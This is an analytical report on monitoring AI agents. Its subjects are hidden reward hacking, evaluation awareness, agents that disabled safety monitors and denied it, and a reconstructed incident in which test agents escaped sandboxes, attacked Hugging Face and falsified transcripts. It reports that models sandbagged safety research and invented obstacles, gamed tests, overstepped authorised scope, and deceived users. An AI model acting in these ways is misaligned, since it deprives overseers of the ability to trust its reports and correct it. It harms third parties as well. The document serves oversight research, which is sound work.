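Whether a monitor should rely on the reasoning depends on how much it can tell from the actions alone. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be incriminating enough for an action-only monitor to flag. If an agent deletes a database it was instructed to preserve, the monitor can identify the violation without seeing the agent's reasoning, and a good excuse in the trace can only make that judgement less reliable.

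Seeing the reasoning is most useful when innocent and culpable behaviour look alike. An agent that gives a wrong answer may have made a mistake or deliberately held back. A written plan to do badly would be strong evidence that it held back, but the absence of a plan is weak evidence of innocence. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of sessions in which Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. Most of the traces contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI tested the pattern by giving Astra matched coding tasks that differed only in their descriptions. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. One of the researchers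 says they have no evidence that this was strategic, and suggests that Astra finds such tasks questionable but does not want to refuse openly.

Reasoning also becomes more useful once someone knows something has gone wrong. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, wrote that the lack of reasoning traces would have greatly hampered the work. Investigators already know the outcome, so a plausible excuse is less likely to make them overlook the violation. They can use the trace to learn what the agents knew and decide which explanations to test.

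For routine monitoring, a company can get some of both benefits by checking each transcript twice. One monitor judges the actions alone, then another reads everything and can add alerts but not cancel any. If the action-only monitor misses 19% of violations, the two together cannot miss more than 19% of the same cases, however persuasive the reasoning is. The second check requires more computing and can add false alarms. If each monitor raised as many false alerts as the invented reviewer, the company would have between 10,000 and 20,000, depending on how many alerts the two shared.

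Under this arrangement, if the action-only monitor had been given the rule about the full test suite, the billing agent's transcript would reach a reviewer, and the agent's plausible explanation could not cancel the alert.

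## Whether agents come to hide their work

The billing agent wrote down its reason for skipping the full test suite, so a reviewer could compare that reason with the rule. Monitoring works only as long as agents keep writing down their reasons and don't interfere with the monitors. Like the nurses with their overdue alerts, agents work under scrutiny. Developers score their work in training, test them repeatedly and read what they write.

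When an agent leaves something out of its account, it may have misread an instruction, taking a rule to cover more or less than the person meant. It may instead have learned to conceal, which can happen when training favours runs that lack the revealing text. An agent can learn this without a plan or any idea of a reader. Concealment is strategic when the agent considers the reader and acts to keep them from finding out.

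Suppose the billing agent reports that the tests pass and doesn't mention the unfinished suite. It may have thought the rule required only as much testing as the tool allows. Its training may have rewarded cheerful reports. Or it may have left the suite out because it reasoned that the manager would object if she knew. The manager would receive the same message in each case, but rewriting the rule will help only if the agent misread it.

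### What training rewards

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever scored well. If the scoring is faulty, the model can learn to earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment that later papers on hidden reasoning often cite. They compared monitors that read an agent's reasoning with monitors that saw only its actions, and found that the reasoning made reward hacking easier to catch. They then used a monitor in training to penalise the model for "bad thoughts". Most of the misbehaviour continued, but the model stopped revealing its intent in its reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026)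 cites several later studies in which pressure from a monitor also obscured the reasoning.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a cheat always earns one point, an honest attempt earns one point 30% of the time, and the developer subtracts a point whenever the monitor finds the cheat in the model's reasoning. An honest attempt then averages 0.3 points, while a cheat earns nothing if the model writes about it and one point if it doesn't. Training will therefore favour cheating without writing about it, even if the model has no information that a monitor exists.

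OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* repeats the company's commitment not to apply this kind of pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. The drawback is that a developer who reads an agent's plan to cheat can't simply penalize the plan. But the developer can still use the plan to find the faulty task and fix it, which removes the reward for cheating.

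Yan and Hewitt's own experiment suggests that leaving the reasoning alone is not enough. They trained pairs of models from three open-weight models. One of each pair received a score that matched the task, and the other received a score that favoured something else. They used three tasks:

- Length: the request set a word limit, but the faulty score rewarded only answers that exceeded it.
- Judging: the model compared two answers that people had liked equally, but the faulty score rewarded it for preferring the one from Google's Gemini to the one from Claude.
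- Coding: the request asked for a program that passed every test, but the faulty score rewarded only programs that passed some tests and failed others.

Both models in a pair received the same prompts, which did not mention the faulty score. The models trained on faulty scores hacked the reward in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the others. The monitor, which read the request and the reasoning, flagged only 18% of the hacking runs. In the length task, answers could be three times the word limit even though the reasoning was mostly about staying within it.

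The training did not score the reasoning, and there was no monitor to evade, so this may not be deceit even though it looks like it. Yan and Hewitt argue that a model reasons mainly about what its prompt contains, while training changes what it does. If so, the trace describes work-as-imagined (the task as the prompt sets it), and only the answer shows work-as-done. A reader unaware of the training would probably think the model was trying to follow the rule and failing.

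The experiment was a severe test because the faulty scores contradicted the request every time, whereas a real scoring error may affect only some attempts, and because the monitor couldn't see the answers. Anyone who counted the words in the answers would have caught the length hack at once, which is another reason to judge actions separately from the reasoning. The preference for Gemini would be harder to catch, because any single verdict might look reasonable and the bias would appear only across many verdicts.

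Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. They gave a language model a selection of high- and low-scoring runs, asked it to describe what the score seemed to reward, and put the description in the prompt during training. The trained models then discussed the faulty aim openly. One wrote that it needed to produce a "buggy solution". Monitorability rose by an average of 0.24 or 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the measure. The remedy leaves the faulty score in place but gives the developer a better chance of noticing the fault.

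### How well models control their reasoning

To hide something in its reasoning, a model needs some control over what the reasoning contains. OpenAI and several universities tested this ability in March 2026 with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary test question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a particular word. The score is the share of traces that comply.

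The conference paper *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that none of the 13 models tested could reliably follow instructions about how to reason, such as one to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time. The models were much better at following such instructions in their visible answers. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to break it.

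Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, though the advantage tapered off. Control fell when models reasoned for longer and when they had more reinforcement learning. In one small model, it fell more than tenfold during training. When the researchers told models that somebody was monitoring their reasoning, control rose slightly. OpenAI concluded that models were unlikely to defeat monitors this way for now, but said it did not know why control was low or whether it would stay low.

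The instructions were a stand-in for real concealment, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test may overestimate or underestimate control. It may underestimate control because a model told to write in lowercase has to comply for the whole trace, while a model hiding a motive may only have to leave out a sentence. The traces that omitted a patient's sex show that models leave out important influences even without being told to.

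The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the newest. GPT-6 Astra has since proved much better than its predecessor at keeping a forbidden task out of its reasoning. A model's control over its reasoning may matter even when nobody asks it to hide anything. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to have more of this control revealed less about hidden side tasks, although tasks that required long reasoning remained much easier to detect. OpenAI treats CoT-Control as an early warning and said it would report the score for new frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

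### People under observation

An agent might also change its conduct when it thinks somebody is watching, without changing its reasoning. The evidence that people do this is less clear than is commonly believed. The best-known studies took place at Western Electric's Hawthorne factory near Chicago in the 1920s and early 1930s. In the usual account, the workers produced more whatever the managers changed, because they were getting attention. Later researchers who reanalysed the records disputed this account, and pay arrangements also changed during some of the experiments.

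The Australian nurses used workarounds even with a researcher beside them, so being observed did not make them follow every rule. The researchers could not tell how many more workarounds the nurses would have used unobserved, because nobody recorded the shifts when no researcher was present.

Researchers who study agents have an advantage here because the software keeps the same kind of record whether or not an agent believes it is being watched, so they can compare the two conditions directly. They can also read the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects or recognises a test, which is called evaluation awareness.

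### What agents do when they suspect a test

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in an OpenAI safety test with the same models in real use. The test measured whether an agent respected a warning that it came across during a task. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex and gives the main figures:

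| Measure | Safety test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that mention being in a test, by model | 57.0% to 83.7% | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| Success in respecting warnings | Lower for all six models | Higher by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points |

The models did worse in the test, apparently because many of them misjudged what OpenAI was testing. If they had been behaving well for an examiner, they would have done better. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. A model that expects such an attack may treat a genuine warning as a trick and ignore it.

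These two percentages alone do not show that the guess caused the behaviour, since difficult cases might have produced both wrong guesses and failures. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised success substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. This is good evidence that what a model believes a test is for affects its behaviour. The size of the gap between tests and real use is less certain, because the researchers could only roughly match the two sets of cases and had only six models.

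According to OpenAI, models that scored better on the test also tended to respect warnings more often in real use. A developer could therefore use the test to compare models, but not to predict how often a model would ignore a warning in practice.

In other experiments, OpenAI and Apollo Research studied covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that special training reduced these actions from 13% to 0.4% for its o3 model. But the researchers also found that recognising a test made models less likely to scheme, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognised that they were being tested.

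In a more recent blog post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that measured agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

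This seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that mentioning an evaluation made no significant difference. But the added line also included what the benchmark measured, so Fable could infer that someone was looking at its conduct as well as its result. The experiments also tested different companies' models with different temptations.

The same post describes a problem that the low cheating rate could have hidden. When peralice skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. On closer inspection, the numbers Fable gave in its explanations differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference mattered. The work-as-disclosed was false, and the code showed what the solutions actually did.

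A model can also behave worse because it expects somebody to grade it. The blog post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 Anthropic study by Qi and colleagues, in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary version on tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It would help with a terrorist plot or try to escape to the internet only if the researchers told it they would grade the task and made the grader clearly visible.

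Models in these experiments seem to do what they think the evaluator rewards, which may be working carefully, succeeding by any means or resisting a trick that isn't there. Test transcripts are therefore poor evidence of how agents ordinarily work unless the test closely resembles the job. Transcripts of real work are better evidence, but even in these, the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study sometimes wrote that they might be in a test. An agent that suspects this may take risks that it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real.

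Counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test also gives only a minimum for how often it does. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, notes that Astra mentioned evaluation much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol even though Astra writes down less of its thinking, so Astra may suspect tests more often than its reasoning shows. Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Anthropic's 2026 risk report extends the concern to monitoring. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* explains that the company thinks its models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe, which would weaken confidence that they cannot exploit gaps in it.

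### Two agents that weakened their monitors

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents interfered with monitoring during ordinary engineering work. The user had not asked the agent to evade anything in either case, and neither agent was attacking a system.

The first is the Slack case that OpenAI also mentions in its account of measuring alignment. On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to create evaluation tasks from employees' feedback in a Slack channel, and told it not to post anything there. According to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, a Czech report, the agent applied this instruction to safety alerts 82 messages later, while repairing the software for the task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* gives the steps:

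1. The monitor that watched the task for misaligned behaviour stalled, and the agent had to repair it.
2. The agent decided at first that the ban on messages did not cover automatic safety alerts. Its sub-agent agreed and warned against silencing them.
3. The agent then changed its mind and ordered the sub-agent to suppress the alerts.
4. The sub-agent emptied the lists of people who received them. The monitor went on recording its findings, but no person was alerted.
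5. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

The final report was true, but it left out what the researcher most needed to know, much as the billing agent's report did.

In the second case, three days later, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference version while keeping the existing tools. Another agent had told Astra not to disable monitoring "even temporarily", according to Metro Libre's *Dos agentes de OpenAI desactivan la monitorización de desalineación durante pruebas rutinarias*. But when Astra delegated the work to a sub-agent, it changed the instruction and said to keep the monitor as appropriate to the reference code, which did not use the monitor.

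Both agents took the looser wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that required it to be absent. Astra reported that the work was finished but mentioned none of this. The user then asked directly whether it had removed the monitor. Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them* quotes the reply, which OpenAI calls false: "No I did not remove an enabled monitor from it."

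Help Net Security reports that no automatic system stopped either run, and that neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages its security team. OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which an agent launched software with monitoring switched off. The monitors still covered the agent, but not what its software did afterwards.

In both October cases, the agents discussed in their reasoning whether the monitor should stay on. They left the decision visible in the transcript, unlike whoever falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face incident, but did not tell the user about it. They also weakened the system that would have reported or recorded later behaviour. A complete transcript of Astra's task would show the removal of the monitor, but not whatever the altered program later did unobserved.

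### Misreading, habit or strategy

OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation for why its agents disabled their own safety monitors. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes the company as undecided about whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

On the published evidence, a misread instruction best explains the Slack case. The agent cited a real instruction, and the user's wording did not say whether it covered automatic alerts. The agent also left the monitor recording its findings, which it would have had good reason to stop if it were trying to hide its own conduct. But it did not simply fail to understand the instruction, since it had already reached the sensible reading and its sub-agent had defended that reading. Somehow the agent came to give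 the user's narrow request more weight than a safeguard meant to protect everyone.

The removal of Astra's monitor also has an innocent explanation, though a weaker one. The reference code had no monitor, and SMARTmania notes that OpenAI doesn't require monitoring in evaluations of weaker models, so software without it may not have looked suspicious. The instruction also became less strict as one agent passed it to another. But Astra had received an explicit prohibition and loosened it itself.

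Misreading can't easily explain the denial. The word "enabled" might reflect a distinction Astra drew between an active monitor and an inactive one, but the user asked a plain question and got a misleading answer. Learned concealment could explain it if training had rewarded reassuring answers, but nobody has shown that this happened here. Strategic concealment could also explain it. The best evidence for that would be reasoning by Astra about what the user would do if they knew, and the press accounts describe none.

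In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four open-weight models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor. GPT-5 read each session and judged whether there was anything to report. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that GPT-5 thought warranted a report. When the researchers required the models to use the tools at least once, or tied tool use to their evaluation, the models filed many more reports, but mostly about minor or imaginary faults. They never reported a case as highly severe.

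The models also favoured the AI monitor. Given a choice of an AI monitor and junior, senior and lead human monitors, they sent most reports to the AI or the junior monitor and almost none to the lead. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models sought out the most lenient monitor and were unwilling to report serious misbehaviour.

Unwillingness is only one possible reason the models didn't report themselves. The misbehaviour was giving in to a hint, using a leaked answer, or tailoring advice to personal details such as the user's age, and a model may not recognise that any of these influenced it. The anaesthetists who forced too much air into patients' lungs would not have reported themselves either. The models' choice of monitor is ambiguous evidence too, because an employee who sincerely thinks a lapse is trivial will also tell a junior colleague before the head of department. The results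 show that a firm can't rely on these models to report themselves, but not that the models are hiding their misbehaviour.

The best-supported general finding is that models can learn concealment, because experiments have produced it by changing only the training. Models can also conceal things strategically when researchers tell them to, as Astra's adversarial tests showed, and some have taken covert actions in artificial tests without being told to. The October cases, especially Astra's denial, justify suspicion about ordinary work, but two incidents cannot show that agents generally try to avoid monitoring.

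OpenAI plans to investigate further by running paired evaluations, rerunning the agents from the same point, and examining the models' internal activations. In a paired evaluation, the company could give Astra 100 tasks in which the reference code lacks a safety monitor, and 100 in which it lacks an equally important component unrelated to oversight, such as one that makes backups. In both sets, another agent would tell Astra to keep the component. If Astra removes the monitor 40 times and the backups 38 times, it probably copies reference code too literally. If it removes the monitor 40 times and the backups 5 times, something about monitoring itself affects its choice, and the company would have to look for the reason in Astra's training. The company could use the same tasks to test the denial by asking Astra afterwards whether it had removed each component.

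OpenAI has set the automatic reviewer for its internal Codex work to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a documented safety case for each kind of work and to stop any work that doesn't meet that requirement. According to SMARTmania, agents already have difficulty switching off the Codex monitor because it runs in the service that handles the model's requests, which they can't reach. By contrast, the monitor that Astra removed was part of the code the user had asked it to change.

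## Reconstructing the July 2026 Hugging Face incident from transcripts

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in that test, so investigators had to work out afterwards what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the incident mainly from the agents' transcripts and messages. The investigators had access to the agents' raw reasoning, which customers and most outside evaluators never see.

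### The test as OpenAI imagined it

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Under the instructions, a flag retrieved any other way would not count.

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, environments meant to be cut off from the internet and from each other. The agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store OpenAI ran internally. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

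On this picture, tens of thousands of agents would work alone on solvable tasks and use the package store only for packages.

### What the agents did

The ExploitGym paper estimates that in 30% to 40% of the programs, nobody can reach the flag through the intended flaw. OpenAI's technical report instead counts the tasks that no model had ever solved, which were 198 of 898. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

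On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed other agents using the same package store. It found it could leave text there and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned board. They divided up the work, and one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

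Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without attacking the program. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent much of the next few days trying to fool the scorer they had imagined. They too had guessed at other people's work from a distance, with no feedback to correct them.

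Some of the agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon about 700 agents were taking part in the attack. A large share of them stopped abruptly at about 01:30 on 12 July. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. Their inquiry was separate from the two groups' review of OpenAI's monitoring system. METR took no payment for it but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models. The three made three visits of about two days each:

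1. On 30 and 31 July, they began with about 80 transcripts and part of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the board. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators drafted a report but could not reach confident conclusions, partly because they did not know what that search had missed.

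2. On 5 and 6 August, they tested the selection. They drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the authors of only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

3. On 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the board. With the earlier ones, this made about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages and found the exact action that had written 93 of them, along with the probable source of six more.

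The second step is the most useful part of the method for anyone else who investigates agents. A search for signs of a break-in finds the agents that behave as the searcher expects, but the resulting transcripts don't show how many others there were. Without the board as a second record to check against, the investigators might have assumed that about 285 transcripts covered most of the incident.

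They also had to reconstruct the order of events, because the transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. They looked for moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for example in a website's reply, and estimated the times in between. To test this method, they hid known times and predicted each one from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to show how the attack spread from hour to hour, but not always accurate enough to show which of two agents had an idea first.

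The investigation used roughly $400,000 in credits, or about $300 per transcript. At that rate, examining ten million transcripts would cost $3 billion. Ordinary transcripts would cost far less because they are much shorter than these, which often ran to many millions of tokens. Even so, a company could not examine all its agents' everyday work this closely.

### The model that read the transcripts

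Three people could not read that much text in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all of the reading. The investigators had it search the whole set 12 times for different kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people or to help other agents. The model explained the context of each passage it found and rated the passage's importance. Other agents running on the same model followed up on these results and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with selected parts of the transcripts.

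Wijk and colleagues call these analysis agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the job would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

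GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it an innocent description. The analysing agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysing agent to review the episode, it suggested the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

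Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. A bias in favour of the agent under analysis would be enough to distort the results, even if the model never lied. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of monitors, a model missed more violations when it could read the offending agent's reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol read millions of tokens of raw reasoning for this analysis.

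This affects some findings more than others. The investigators could check for themselves that the board existed and that a message was quoted correctly. The least secure findings are judgements that something was rare in the transcripts, such as plans to deceive people, because an analyst inclined to excuse the agents would leave out those passages. A model from another developer could have reread a random sample of the transcripts to check for such omissions.

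The investigators also couldn't rerun the agents under different conditions, as the invented company did to find out why its billing agent skipped the tests. OpenAI had cut off access to the research model behind most of the attack, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

### What the reasoning added

The agents' reasoning suggests that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Someone who saw only their actions, which included searching Hugging Face for material about security tests, would probably have concluded that they wanted the answers. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack in much the same way, as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

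The evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The analysing model labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or runs for roughly 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the motives overlap, since another agent's run might reveal how the scorer had judged it. But the agents' earlier work also supports the scorer as the main motive, because they could already generate any flag they needed and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution to steal.

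The best way to prevent a repeat depends on the agents' motive. If they were looking for answers, OpenAI could help by keeping test solutions off the internet. If they were trying to understand an imaginary scorer, OpenAI would do better to remove the impossible tasks and explain how it scores the rest.

The reasoning also explains behaviour that would otherwise look like a malfunction. Some agents tried to disable the program they were supposed to attack, which would almost certainly make them fail. Others ended their runs with computing budget left. In both cases, they were running experiments for the benefit of the group. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One volunteer received a message telling it to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". It agreed, reasoning that it had no way to repair its own chances and that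 the team wanted the test.

The agents understood the limits of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But such objections rarely changed what the agents did, so clearer instructions alone would probably not have stopped them.

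Finally, the reasoning shows whom the agents were trying to deceive. At least 20% of them expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were about 50%. Whenever the investigators saw an agent give a reason for tampering, the reason was to fool the automated scorer. The agents rarely mentioned people at OpenAI, but their concealment was strategic because they were thinking about a reader.

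That is only mildly reassuring, because traces often omit things that matter, and the investigators' first search for deception missed the falsified tool results they later found. Some agents also hid what they were doing from people at Hugging Face, for example by giving the malicious change an innocent-sounding description.

The investigators also searched for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. One considered whether it could notify anybody and noted that it had no user. Another reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not part of its task. In a log of actions, these agents would look the same as the hundreds that never considered alerting anyone. Nobody knows whether they would have used a reporting channel, but OpenAI could easily find out by adding one to future tests.

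### What stayed unknown

The investigators estimate that the agents in their final set of transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of it. Some transcripts end too early. Others have gaps because an agent's environment reset, which erased the agent's recent history from both the transcript and its context. After one such reset, an agent found messages on the board that it had evidently written but had no record of sending.

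Some agents also communicated through other parts of the package store, and some exchanged files through outside services or Hugging Face itself. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages that passed through the store. The investigators think the outside channels carried only a small minority of the relevant communication, but they would have missed any channel that agents never mentioned on the board or in their transcripts.

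The investigators never learned why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July, including every major attack coordinator they had identified. The agents had not yet found a general way to fool the scorer, and the transcripts don't show whether they would have found one with more time.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the earlier training runs in which agents had first used improvised boards, and the following days, when agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, OpenAI's safeguards, or its response. OpenAI's technical report covers much of this, but Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication and did not check its claims.

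OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report. It limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, whereas the private version had over 100, so they paraphrased the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot see what those decisions were.

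People with good access to the records can still disagree about a simple fact. Both reports describe an agent finding Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, but Wijk and colleagues count two working credentials and OpenAI counts 14.

### What OpenAI noticed, and what the replay found

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the attack. Its technical report gives these dates:

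| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission | The report describes no company-wide response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the package store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
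| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store | Staff replaced the store and tightened access; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to the store | Responders investigated and stopped ExploitGym |
| 20 July | Evidence from the investigation matched Hugging Face's | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began containment |

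OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack, counting from 11 July, when they first got data out of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

The June alert is the most instructive. Responders found an earlier message board 11 days before agents set up the one they used in the attack. Yet in early July, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not recognise that a board existed or what it meant. The people deciding whether to resume the tests apparently lacked an accurate picture of how the agents worked, even though others in the company had one.

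When OpenAI later replayed the incident, its new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and over 30 hours before the breach, which shows that the transcripts contained enough evidence for an early warning. But OpenAI had studied this incident while improving the monitors, so the replay is weak evidence that they would catch a different one. For example, the monitors may have learned to recognise message boards and impossible tasks but still miss a group of agents that coordinates in some other way.

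A replay of one incident also doesn't measure false alarms. A monitor that flagged every long run would have warned OpenAI early too, but staff would soon have started ignoring it. To judge the result, an outsider would need to know how many alerts the same monitors raised on ordinary runs from that week.

In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached an outside website just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before the breach. If "over 30 hours" means only slightly more than 30, the replay must date the escape from a later event, on 9 or 10 July. That could be sensible, but it would mean the monitors had missed the first internet contact or treated it as minor.

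A replay can't show what people would have done after an alert. On 27 June, responders had an alert and a largely correct explanation, but the test continued. A replay also can't show how the agents would have reacted to the monitors. In a live test, agents that had built tools to track unexplained resets might also have noticed that somebody was stopping their peers, and changed their behaviour.

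Live detection, as in the September breach, avoids these problems because nobody knows the outcome in advance and the staff have to respond, but that was only one case. OpenAI could get more such evidence by freezing its monitors and having outsiders stage incidents that its developers have never seen.

### Records the agents could not write to

Agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts. At least 96 of these transcripts showed a command or result that did not match what had happened. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed at least one known case. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible earlier in the same transcripts. The investigators found no transcript in which an agent had changed an earlier entry, though many agents wanted to.

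The falsified passages do not undermine the overall account of the incident, but they show that an agent's transcript can differ from its actions. The hopeful argument for transcripts assumes this can't happen because the same text produces both. But tool results reach the transcript through software, and these agents had gained control of some of it. A careful agent might have left a falsified passage that looked normal, and the investigators acknowledge that they could have missed it.

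In its technical report, OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues say the transcripts they were given contained results that agents had altered. The two reports came out on the same day, and neither explains the discrepancy. OpenAI may have been referring to separate logs, or may not have counted the small tests. OpenAI's claim is wrong if its monitors read the same transcripts as Wijk and colleagues.

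Agents often edited or deleted logs inside their own environments, but this did not change the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those through a separate system. The message board was less secure, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had gained enough control over its storage to alter it. The investigators saw no successful deletions and think significant changes are unlikely, but can't rule them out.

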